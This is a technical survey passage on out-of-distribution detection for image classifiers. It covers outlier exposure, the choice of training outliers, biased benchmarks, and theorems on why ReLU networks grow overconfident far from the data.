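All the ideal scores contain p, which compares real images with the particular outliers in the training set. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a narrow set of outliers by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with only images of house numbers as outliers. With s₁, the extra class rejected every house number in the test but accepted 100% of uniform noise. The uniform target did little better on noise, accepting 92%.

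Changing the outliers also had a larger effect than changing the loss. When 80 Million Tiny Images replaced OpenImages, the share of CIFAR-100 photographs accepted fell from 72.0% to 24.8% for the extra class with s₁, and from 54.1% to 26.1% for the uniform target. Some of this improvement probably came from the outliers' resemblance to CIFAR-100 photographs, since both CIFAR datasets were selected from 80 Million Tiny Images. The experiments also differed in data augmentation.

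### Density estimation as a comparison with noise

This dependence seems to extend to density models, even though they learn only from real images. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that an ideal density model ranks inputs in exactly the same order as an ideal classifier trained to tell real images from uniform noise.

The proof is short. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise has a density of 1 everywhere. Let r(x) be the density of real images at x. For a training set with equal numbers of real images and noise images, Bayes' rule gives

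$$p(x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + 1}$$

Densities of 0.5, 2 and 8 become probabilities of 33%, 67% and 89%. The probability always rises with the density, so the inputs stay in the same order. A different proportion of noise would replace the 1 in the denominator with another positive constant, which doesn't affect the order either.

Using density as a detection score is therefore equivalent, in the ideal case, to training with static as the outliers. There is little reason to expect a comparison with static to separate photographs of animals and vehicles from photographs of house numbers. This helps explain why, in the earlier result, a density model gave house numbers a higher probability than its own training photographs.

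The same reasoning applies to detectors that divide one density by another. Ideally, they rank images in the same order as a classifier trained to distinguish the two sources of images, and that classifier is usually easier to train than two density models.

In practice, the density model PixelCNN++ and the noise classifier both had an AUROC of 100% on uniform noise, but their results differed widely on photographs. On house numbers, PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 7.1% and the noise classifier 71.2%. On classrooms, the figures were 89.0% and 34.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attributed this to chance. Uniform noise almost never produces anything like a photograph, so learning to reject it does not determine how a network ranks one photograph against another.

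### Limits of the ideal analysis

The formulas describe networks trained on unlimited data, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real networks may approach that ideal infinitely slowly. A network's design also affects its outputs on inputs it wasn't trained on. If neither the real images nor the training outliers include anything like x, then p is zero divided by zero, and the formulas don't determine the network's output.

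One of their experiments shows how much training can matter. A separate network trained only to distinguish CIFAR-10 from OpenImages estimates the same p as an extra class does, so in theory it should rank inputs as well as s₁. Its mean FPR95 was 23.5%, but this fell to 19.6% when the detector shared its internal features with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier benefited too. Thresholding its confidence accepted only 29.3% of outliers, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary classifier, even though no outlier loss was applied to its outputs.

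Accuracy can also differ from what the theory predicts. With the uniform target, an ideal network adds the same amount, (1 − p)/K, to the probability of every class, so the most probable class should stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. Such images may lie outside both parts of the training data, where the formula doesn't apply.

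More data of the same kind would not remove the main limitation. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on a detector's error on unseen outliers. Some terms in the bound depend on the training error, the number of examples and the complexity of the network. Another term measures the shift from training outliers to test outliers. It is the most that any detector ideal for the training outliers can disagree with an ideal detector for the test outliers. Better training on the same kinds of outlier cannot reduce this term, because it is defined using detectors that are already ideal for them.

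The bound concerns only the decision to accept or reject, so it applies equally to an extra class and to the uniform target with a threshold. But it describes the worst detector that fits the training data, and real networks may do much better.

### A large difference on plant diseases

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, the study of plant disease classifiers, the two methods gave very different results with the same 1,600 training outliers. The real images were photographs of apple leaves in one healthy and four diseased classes. The outliers came from ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the AUROC on three kinds of unseen outlier.

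| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate sigmoids, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Uniform target | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The study treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound because it requires labelled outliers from the start. But the uniform target also requires knowing which training images are outliers, so this requirement doesn't explain the gap.

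Differences in training are a more likely cause. The network with an extra class used separate sigmoids, which improved detection considerably even without outliers. It also started from ImageNet weights and was trained on leaves and outliers together. The network with the uniform target used softmax and started as a trained leaf classifier, which was then fine-tuned at a low learning rate.

The ideal formulas support this explanation. The extra class separated leaves from the test outliers almost perfectly, so p must be high for nearly all leaves and low for nearly all the outliers. An ideal network trained with the uniform target would then give the outliers a confidence close to 20%, the minimum for five classes. Most leaves would score much higher, since the classifiers identified about 94% of them correctly, so this network should have separated the two groups nearly as well as the extra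 class did.

The uniform target may have been harder to train on so few images. Combining a high outlier weight with a high learning rate made the network give nearly even predictions for real leaves as well. Training from scratch with the uniform target did not converge stably on about 10,000 images.

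## Which outliers teach a network to reject unseen ones

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with only house numbers as outliers, using either an extra class or the uniform target. With both methods, the networks accepted at least 92% of uniform noise, so a poor choice of outliers can undo the benefit of either one. Four properties of an outlier collection might matter: how many images it has, whether they are real, how varied they are, and how closely they resemble the classifier's own classes.

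### Size

The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset is far larger than outlier exposure needs. Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of it because their fine-tuning was brief. When they cut the dataset to 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, detection became only negligibly worse.

### Realism

The easiest way to get outliers is to damage the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding noise to them, but the network memorized the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. It could reduce the loss by recognizing that pattern alone, which doesn't appear in other outliers, such as a photograph of an unfamiliar animal.

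Artificial outliers can still work when the real images are simple. Roos's digit classifiers, for example, learned from mixed and shuffled digits to reject a kind of image they had not seen in training. Hendrycks and colleagues limited their conclusion about noise to complex real images.

Real outliers can come from different sources. For the film review classifier, replacing Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, raised the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%, although the two collections have very different statistics.

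### Diversity

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of diversity with AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. AUPR averages the precision over all levels of recall.

Suppose a test has two outliers and ten real images, and a detector ranks the outliers first and fourth. Precision is 100% at the first outlier and 50% at the second, so AUPR is 75%. AUROC is 90%, because 18 of the 20 pairs of an outlier and a real image are in the right order. AUPR is lower because it compares the two false alarms with the small number of outliers instead of the larger number of real images. A score that ranks images at random gets an AUPR equal to the share of outliers in the test, which was about 17% in these experiments.

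A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average AUPR of 78.5%. This rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. In the main experiment, average AUPR was 59.2% with ordinary training and 90.5% with outliers from Tiny Images.

Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so the sets with more classes were probably also larger. Another result better separates the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers were CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images but only ten classes. A subset of Tiny Images with the same number of images had been nearly as good as the full collection.

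Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) had already found in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* that a narrow set of outliers can completely fail to teach a network to reject unseen ones. They trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers and a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers, both with the uniform target. The table gives the share of outliers rejected at a threshold that accepts 95% of real images, before and after adding the outliers to training.

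| Test outliers | House-number classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 47.4% → 99.9% | 13.7% → 99.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 49.0% → 100.0% | 13.6% → 9.9% |
| LSUN scenes | 46.3% → 100.0% | 14.0% → 10.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 56.1% → 100.0% | 2.8% → 3.3% |

The photographs varied so much that the first network could succeed by accepting only images that look like house numbers. The second network only had to reject images that look like house numbers, and learning to do that doesn't teach it to reject a photograph of a kitchen or a frame of static.

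### Closeness to the real classes

Training outliers don't have to resemble the outliers the network later encounters. A house-number classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with ordinary photographs as outliers also rejected emojis and letters from street signs. With the threshold set to catch 95% of a collection of icons, outlier training cut the share of house numbers wrongly rejected from 11.4% to 0.3%.

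A network can learn to reject unseen outliers better when its training outliers resemble the real classes. In their experiments with text, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by processing the outliers to look more like the real texts. Without this step, a network can reduce the loss by using superficial differences, such as formatting, and learn little about content.

However, concentrating on difficult outliers can make a network worse at detecting others. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried online hard example mining, which gives extra weight to the outliers the network currently handles worst. The network became better at detecting the hardest outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise. Wan and colleagues have since proposed, as future work, giving more weight to outliers related to the real classes and less to unrelated ones. If the earlier result holds, this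 would improve detection of unfamiliar animals but could worsen detection of static.

### Generating outliers near the real classes

Lee and colleagues thought that outliers close to the real images would be the most useful, because a network that learns where the real classes end might also become less confident everywhere beyond them. They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When they drew 100 outliers from a 100-unit-wide square, the network remained overconfident in areas near the real points. When they drew the same number from a 40-unit-wide square around the classes, the network was confident only near the real points, even when tested over the whole large square.

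The smaller square has one outlier per 16 square units, compared with one per 100 in the larger square. Lee and colleagues expected that enough outliers from the larger square would give the same result, but thought that images might need an almost infinite number.

To produce nearby outliers for images, they used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. This consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real ones. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. An ordinary generator learns to make D(x) high. Lee and colleagues added a second goal, so that their generator minimizes the average over its pictures of

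$$\beta\left(L_{\text{out}}(x) - \log K\right) + \log\left(1 - D(x)\right)$$

The first term is zero when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the K classes, and it grows as the prediction becomes more confident. The second term falls as the picture becomes more realistic. A convincing picture of a lion has a low second term but a high first term, while static has a high second term. The best compromise is a picture near the edge of the real classes. The classifier and the GAN train alternately, and the classifier uses the generated pictures as outliers.

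On CIFAR-10, training with generated pictures as outliers raised the share of LSUN scenes rejected from 14.0% to 39.1%. Training with real pictures of house numbers had lowered it to 10.5%, so the generated pictures were much better outliers than this narrow collection of real ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues then compared the generator with a varied image collection, Tiny Images. They trained classifiers with Lee and colleagues' code and fine-tuned them on Tiny Images. The table gives FPR95, which here is the share of real images wrongly flagged.

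| Classifier | Ordinary training | With the generator | After adding real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

The generator did a little better by AUROC, which rose from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10, but the real outliers then raised it to 97.2%. The generator also had a harder task in this comparison than in the original paper. Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network for each kind of test outlier, using examples of that kind, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and one network for all kinds.

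The generator's main weakness may be that its outliers cover too little of the boundary. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) tested it on points in a plane and found that, even after much tuning, its outliers were near the real points but left parts of the boundary empty. The first term of the loss scores each picture separately, so it doesn't penalize a generator for missing part of the boundary. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) presented another generator, whose outliers formed a closed boundary around the points in a similar test. But a boundary in the plane is only a curve, and the boundary of a set of images is far harder to cover.

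### Mixing and synthesizing outliers

A simpler way to get images between the real classes and the outliers is to average the two. Mixture outlier exposure, or MixOE, combines a real image and an outlier in random proportions, and mixes their targets in the same way:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}} \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)u$$

Here λ is the share of the real image, y gives probability 1 to that image's class, and u is the uniform target. For a classifier of lions, buses and teapots, a mixture of 70% lion and 30% static has a target of 80% for lion and 10% for each of the others. The network thus learns to lower its confidence gradually as the share of static grows, whereas plain outlier exposure trains it only on unmixed images.

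Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried mixing the logits of the two images instead of their pixels. They also tested a consistency penalty that pushes the logits of a mixed image toward the mixture of the separate logits. Their real classes were kinds of bird, aircraft or butterfly. The training outliers were web photographs of other things, and the test outliers were held-out kinds of the same subject. The table gives results for one setting of the mixing proportions.

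| Method | FPR95, birds | FPR95, aircraft | FPR95, butterflies | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pixels (MixOE) | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 84.9% |
| Mixed pixels, consistency penalty | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 79.6% |
| Mixed logits | 12.8% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 82.8% |
| Mixed logits, consistency penalty | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 81.5% |

Mixing logits alone was worse than mixing pixels. The consistency penalty improved detection in most cases but made the networks worse at classifying birds. All these error rates are very low for outliers so similar to the real classes, whereas Wan and colleagues' method still accepted about half of the near outliers for ImageNet-200. Shinohara and colleagues did not compare their method with plain outlier exposure, so their results don't show how much mixing contributed to the low error rates.

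Other methods create outliers inside the network. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. VOS, for example, estimates how the features of each real class are distributed and samples unlikely features as outliers, so it needs no outlier images. Several other methods synthesize more informative outliers from an existing collection, to narrow the gap between the outliers in training and those in use. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues described generating diverse outliers as one of the two main directions in outlier exposure research.

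### When a few random photographs are enough

Some studies of anomaly detection found that very few outliers can be enough. An anomaly detector only has to distinguish normal images from everything else, without naming classes. In the usual test, the normal images all come from one class of a dataset, such as airplanes, and the anomalies come from its other classes.

In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary two-class network to tell the normal class from random photographs of other things. On a test with 30 ImageNet classes, 64 random photographs were enough to beat the earlier methods in their comparison. In a follow-up, *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) added a stronger method to the comparison and needed about 256. Even a single class of outliers worked fairly well. For example,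 a network trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not automobiles.

The choice of photographs mattered more when there were very few. Liznerski and colleagues ran an evolutionary search for the best and worst single outlier for each of ten ImageNet classes. The two-class network had an average AUROC of 75.5% with the best outliers and 26.3% with the worst, well below chance. The worst outliers often had similar colours to the normal images. An outlier close to the normal images may therefore be a poor choice when it is the only one, even though such outliers can help in a larger set.

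Ruff and colleagues suggested that a single photograph is so useful for training because it contains information at many scales, from overall colour to fine texture. To test this, they blurred the outliers but not the normal images, and detection quickly got worse. However, the network could have simply learned to reject blurred pictures. Liznerski and colleagues later blurred the normal images too and searched again for the best single outlier. AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 68.5%, hardly lower than the 69.9% for sharp images. The two experiments used different numbers of outliers, but the second suggests that the loss of fine detail doesn't fully explain why detection got worse in the first.

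### Where random photographs fail

Random photographs were far less useful for finding factory defects. Liznerski and colleagues used MVTec-AD, which has images of products such as screws, bottles and carpet. Its anomalies are damaged examples of the same product. With the full set of random photographs as outliers, the two-class network had an AUROC of 66%, while the best existing methods reached about 99%. Using more photographs made little difference.

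The difference comes from which features the network has to learn. A network that separates airplanes from random photographs has to learn something about the shape and setting of airplanes, which also helps it reject ships and birds. Separating screws from random photographs only requires learning roughly what a screw looks like, and a screw with a damaged thread still fits that description, so these training outliers don't require the network to learn the details of the thread. Some of the successful methods for MVTec-AD instead train on artificial anomalies.

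Between these extremes, random photographs helped less as the distinctions became finer. The table lists the AUROC of the two-class network and of CLIP, which matches images with captions and received no outliers or further training. The training outliers for the digits were handwritten letters.

| Normal images | Two-class network with outliers | CLIP without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| One of 30 ImageNet classes | 97.7% | 99.9% |
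| One CIFAR-10 class | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| One species of bird | 84.1% | 97.1% |
| One kind of texture | 73.3% | 90.2% |
| One MNIST digit | 98.4% | 59.0% |

CLIP had already learned a great deal about birds and textures from 400 million captioned images. Its training data may also have included some of the anomalies. Its poor result on digits shows that such pretraining does not always replace suitable outliers.

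The finding that a few photographs are enough also applies less well to the classifiers in the preceding sections, because their real images come from many classes. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all but one of the classes as normal, their networks needed more outliers to do well.

### Learning the difference between two datasets

If the images of the target classes and the training outliers come from collections that differ in resolution, compression or framing, a network can also learn to separate them by that difference instead of by what the images show. The usual test on held-out images from the same two collections cannot reveal this, because those images differ in the same way.

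Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, therefore proposed a test with three datasets, one each for the real images, the training outliers and the test outliers. For example, a detector might learn to tell photographs from handwritten digits and then have to tell photographs from pictures of clothes. They ran 308 combinations for each method, with equal numbers of real images and outliers, so guessing would be right half the time.

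A network trained directly to separate the first two datasets was almost always right on new images from them, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third dataset. Methods that learn only a threshold for an existing score lost less accuracy, because one threshold cannot encode much about a particular set of outliers. But none of the methods was reliable on larger images, and even the best had an average accuracy below 80%.

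Shafaei and colleagues took most of their training outliers from a single narrow dataset, so their test was harsher than tests of outlier exposure with millions of varied images. They recommended using the largest variety of outliers available.

### Tests that reward the wrong distinction

A network can score well on some standard tests by telling datasets apart. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines a near outlier as an image that looks like the real images but shows none of the real classes, and a shifted image as one that looks different but shows a real class. A network that has learned only how two datasets differ would tend to accept near outliers and reject shifted images. Mukhoti and colleagues generated images of both kinds and found that leading detectors did consistently worse on them than on standard tests.

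A common test for CIFAR-10 classifiers treats every photograph in Tiny ImageNet as an outlier. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that about 15% of these photographs show CIFAR-10 classes. For example, six of the Tiny ImageNet classes are dog breeds. The researchers counted all photographs of CIFAR-10 classes as real inputs instead of outliers, then measured FPR95, here the share of outliers accepted, for three published detectors.

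| Detector | Original test | After regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN (no training outliers) | 0.46% | 55.0% |
| Energy score (no training outliers) | 1.56% | 50.6% |
| MCD (training outliers) | 0.01% | 68.6% |

After regrouping, ODIN and the energy score did only a little better than a hypothetical detector that separates the two datasets perfectly but ignores what the pictures show, and MCD did worse. Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, and regrouping gives about 11,500 real images, of which 1,500 come from Tiny ImageNet. To accept 95% of the real images, the hypothetical detector has to accept all 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and 925 of the 1,500 from Tiny ImageNet, or 62%. The outliers are the other Tiny ImageNet photographs, which it can't tell from the real ones, so it also accepts about 62% of them.

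The same problem can affect training, because a large collection from the web will include pictures of the real classes. In 2025, Peng and colleagues compared methods under these conditions, using Tiny ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, as the unlabelled source of outliers. The table gives the share of outliers accepted (FPR95), averaged over six test collections.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
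|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 50.0% | 81.7% |
| LogitNorm, no outliers | 46.6% | 82.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 50.5% | 80.1% |
| UDG | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| PSA | 13.1% | 60.4% |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure was no better than methods that used no outliers. Yang and colleagues' method, UDG, repeatedly groups all the training images by their features. If images labelled as dogs dominate a group, for example, UDG treats the unlabelled images in that group as dogs. It uses the remaining unlabelled images as outliers.

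PSA, Peng and colleagues' own method, sorts the unlabelled images by energy instead. For CIFAR-10, it treats an image as real if its energy is lower than that of 90% of the labelled images, treats it as an outlier if its energy is higher than that of 70% of them, and discards the rest. Forcing every image into one group or the other raised FPR95 from 13.1% to 20.5%, so discarding the doubtful images was important. These figures are averages over six test collections, one of which was Tiny ImageNet itself, so the test was somewhat easier than one on entirely new sources.

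### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Many of the best-known results for CIFAR classifiers depend on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its creators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and pictures. They also asked researchers to delete their copies. Liznerski and colleagues still used it in 2022 to compare their results with earlier ones. They pointed out that an advantage of a small set of outliers is that people can check it.

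Newer studies have used replacements such as OpenImages and Tiny ImageNet, so their figures are not directly comparable with the older ones. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the uniform target accepted about half as many CIFAR-100 photographs when its training outliers came from Tiny Images instead of OpenImages. A new method may therefore be better than outlier exposure even if it reports a worse figure than outlier exposure did in 2018.

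Tiny Images was also unusually well suited to this purpose because the CIFAR pictures came from it. A network could not easily tell CIFAR images from outliers by differences in collection or resizing, so it had to use what the pictures showed. Any replacement from another source makes that shortcut more likely.

### When outliers are scarce

For some tasks, nobody has a large collection of suitable outliers. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detecting machine faults from sound recordings. Recordings of working machines are plentiful, but faults are rare, and collecting a varied set of fault recordings takes a long time.

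One answer is a detector that can learn from real examples alone and makes use of outliers if there are any. Liznerski and colleagues tested such a method, called hypersphere classification. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, φ(x), and the probability that the image is normal is

$$e^{-\lVert \varphi(x) \rVert^2}$$

An image whose φ has length 0.5 has a 78% probability of being normal, and one whose φ has length 2 has a 2% probability. Training pulls normal images towards the origin and pushes outliers away. The normal region is therefore a ball around the origin, whereas an ordinary two-class network accepts everything on one side of a boundary, however far from it.

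With very few outliers, the ball worked better than the ordinary network. The ordinary network overtook it at about eight outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet. The ball also scored slightly higher on factory defects, at about 70% against 66%, though neither result would be good enough to use in a factory.

Hofmann and colleagues apply the same formula to language models, replacing the length of φ with a learned distance between a text and the training texts. A weight controls the influence of the outliers, and setting it to zero gives a detector that needs no outliers. Even without them, a news summarizer using the method accepted an average of 4.7% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. For a translation model, the improvement was much smaller, from 77.1% to 70.4%.

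## Whether a finite set of negative examples can cover all unrecognizable images

Even the largest collection of training outliers contains a tiny part of what a camera or an attacker could send to a classifier. This suggests an argument that training on negative examples can never prevent all confident errors:

1. Nearly all possible images are unrecognizable.
2. Training constrains a network only through the finite number of images it receives.
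3. A search can reach images that those constraints don't cover.
4. Therefore, some unrecognizable images will still get high confidence.

Dhamija and colleagues made a similar argument about classes. There are infinitely many possible classes and a classifier knows only finitely many, so training can include only a small subset of the unknown ones.

The argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee. But its conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a single training example can change a network's outputs for a vast number of other images.

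### Counting images

With about 10^1,888 possible images the size of an MNIST digit, even a million training outliers would leave practically all of them unseen.

However, the same reasoning would imply that networks cannot learn to read digits. Changing any subset of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image of a handwritten 3 by one brightness level gives 2^784, or about 10^236, versions that look the same to people. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, yet networks trained on it misread fewer than 1% of new digits because they learn features that many images share.

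A rule based on image features can also cover most unrecognizable images. Nearly all of the 10^1,888 images look like static, and their neighbouring pixels differ on average by about a third of the brightness range. Digits have large plain areas, so their average difference is much smaller. A rule that rejects every image with an average difference above a fifth of the range would therefore reject almost all of the 10^1,888 images.

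Such a rule would still accept smooth noise, stripes and many CPPN patterns. Even if it wrongly accepted only one image in 10^100, it would accept about 10^1,788 images. Whether training on outliers works therefore depends on whether the features that separate real images from the training outliers also separate them from other outliers, which can't be settled by counting images.

A finite set of negative examples sometimes fails to cover the images a classifier should reject. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with unfamiliar classes but not on MNIST, probably because MNIST differs so much from natural images.

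### Average error and searched-for error

"The network rejects unrecognizable images" can mean that it makes few confident errors on a fixed collection of outliers, or that no search can find a confident error. These claims need different tests:

| Test | What it measures | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the source of the training outliers | Average error on familiar kinds of outlier | Other kinds of outlier |
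| Collections absent from training | Average error on those collections | Other collections and searched-for images |
| A new search against the trained network | Whether that search finds a confident error | Longer or different searches |

A network can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose it makes no confident errors on 10,000 random samples of uniform noise. We can then be 95% sure that its error rate on such noise is below about 0.03%. But an error rate of 0.03% would still leave more than 10^1,884 fooling images among all possible 28 × 28 images, and a search needs to find only one. For example, the fifteenth MNIST network in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment rejected nearly all held-out fooling images but was fooled by a new search.

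Hein and colleagues measured both kinds of error on noise. They trained networks to assign every class equal probability on smooth noise, then tested them on new noise of the same kind. They also took 200 gradient steps from each noise image to raise the network's confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The table gives mean confidence.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, noise | Ordinary network, after search | Trained on noise, noise | Trained on noise, after search |
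|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| SVHN | 72.0% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 98.5% |

Training on noise reduced the networks' average confidence on noise to its minimum of 1/K, where K is the number of classes. On three of the four datasets, the search still found images close to the noise that the networks classified confidently. The CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 3.2% on these images, so it was nearly always more confident in them than in real photographs.

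The MNIST result is an exception to the third premise, because this search failed almost completely. It shows that training on a finite sample can also prevent confident errors on images near the sample. It doesn't prove that the network had no confident errors, because the search stayed close to noise, and the same network had a mean confidence of 78.7% on a dataset that includes handwritten letters.

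### Why confidence grows along a ray

The most direct support for the coverage argument is a theorem that Hein and colleagues proved about ReLU networks. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The theorem shows that in networks of these units, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence as close to 100% as desired.

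The network is piecewise linear. Within a region where the same units are active, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many such regions. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

As α increases from zero, the ray αx starts at the origin, a black image, and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The ray cannot leave a region and return to it later, because each region is convex and would also contain the stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times.

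**One logit then pulls away from the others.** In that last region, each logit has the form

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

where the slope s_k depends on the direction x. If class k has the largest slope, its confidence is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\alpha(s_k - s_j) - (a_k - a_j)}}$$

Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, so p_k approaches 100%.

Suppose the logits along a ray are 2α − 3 for lion, 1.5α + 4 for bus and 1 for teapot. Bus has the highest logit until lion overtakes it at α = 14. The confidence in lion is 95.3% at α = 20 and 99.97% at α = 30. Dividing all the logits by a constant greater than 1, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the confidence reaches these levels further along the ray.

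The theorem assumes that no two logits have the same linear part in any region. Two logits can then change at the same rate only along exceptional directions, which together have zero volume. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition, and they knew of no way to train one to violate it. A network trained with the uniform target would have to violate it in every outermost region to keep its predictions uniform at all distances.

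### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter for images

Pixel values have a limited range, so only the start of a ray contains valid images. If the brightest pixel in an image has the value 0.8, the image leaves the range from 0 to 1 when α exceeds 1.25. In the example above, lion didn't have the highest score until α = 14. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any valid image gets high confidence. Evidence that some do comes from experiments, including a test in which Hein and colleagues moved scaled-up noise back into the valid range.

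The number of valid images is also finite, so a large enough ReLU network could in principle give the right answer for every one. No one can therefore prove that every network must make confident errors on images.

The theorem shows that some output approaches 100%, but if the classifier has an extra class, that output may be the extra class's. Hein and colleagues wrote that a reject option would not help. This is true if the classifier rejects inputs by their confidence, but not if it has an extra class whose output is highest in every direction.

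### An extra class that wins in every direction

A ReLU network can have such an extra class. Start with any ReLU classifier for K classes. Its logits can grow only at a limited rate, so there is a number L such that no logit rises by more than L when the pixel values change by a total of 1. Now add this extra logit:

$$z_{K+1}(x) = M \sum_i \big[\max(0, x_i) + \max(0, -x_i)\big] - B$$

The bracket equals the absolute value of pixel i, so two ReLU units per pixel are enough to compute it. If M is larger than L, the extra logit grows faster than every other logit along every ray from the origin. The constant B can be large enough to keep the extra class from winning on any of the real training images. Writing ‖x‖ for the sum of absolute pixel values, the extra class has the largest logit whenever

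$$\lVert x \rVert > \frac{B + \max_k z_k(0)}{M - L}$$

The earlier one-dimensional classifier shows why training may not produce this solution. It was trained on outliers near 0, buses near 1 and lions near 3. Its logits were 0 for the extra class, 10x − 5 for bus and 20x − 25 for lion, so it classified x = 100 as a lion. Changing the extra logit to 40 · max(0, x − 4) fixes this. At x = 100, the extra logit is 3,840 and the lion logit is 1,975, so the network rejects the input. But the change leaves the logits near the training examples the same, so it doesn't lower the training loss.

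The new unit outputs zero at 0, 1 and 3, so it has no effect on the training loss. The gradient for its weight of 40 is also zero, so training leaves that weight at its starting value, whether that is 40 or zero. Both networks fit the training data equally well, but only one rejects distant inputs.

A training outlier at x = 10 would change this. The unit outputs 6 there, so training would raise its weight until the network rejected the outlier. This would also raise the extra logit at every other point above 4. One well-placed outlier can therefore help the network reject an unlimited range of inputs, whereas a million more near 0 would not affect this weight. Even the repaired network makes confident errors closer to the data, such as at x = 5, where the lion logit is 75 and the extra logit is 40.

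### A shell of outliers around the data

A finite set of outliers might cover all unrecognizable images if it surrounded the real classes, which Lee and colleagues hoped to achieve with their generator.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues tested this idea in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They used two classes of points in a plane, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. Any point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as an outlier. The training outliers lay close to this boundary, and the test outliers covered a square 100 units wide.

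The network trained with the uniform target was highly confident about many points far beyond the shell, while the network with an extra class rejected the test outliers. Results were similar with different numbers of hidden units or input dimensions, and with sigmoid units instead of ReLU, although the sigmoid networks made fewer confident errors. Both methods worked when the training outliers came from the whole square.

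A simple calculation suggests why the methods differ. Suppose the real lions end at x = 1 and the shell is at x = 2. With the uniform target, the lion logit might exceed the bus logit by 10 at x = 1 and equal it at x = 2. If the gap keeps changing at the same rate, the bus logit exceeds the lion logit by 10 at x = 3, which gives "bus" a confidence above 99.99%. To prevent this, the network has to learn to keep the two logits equal beyond the shell.

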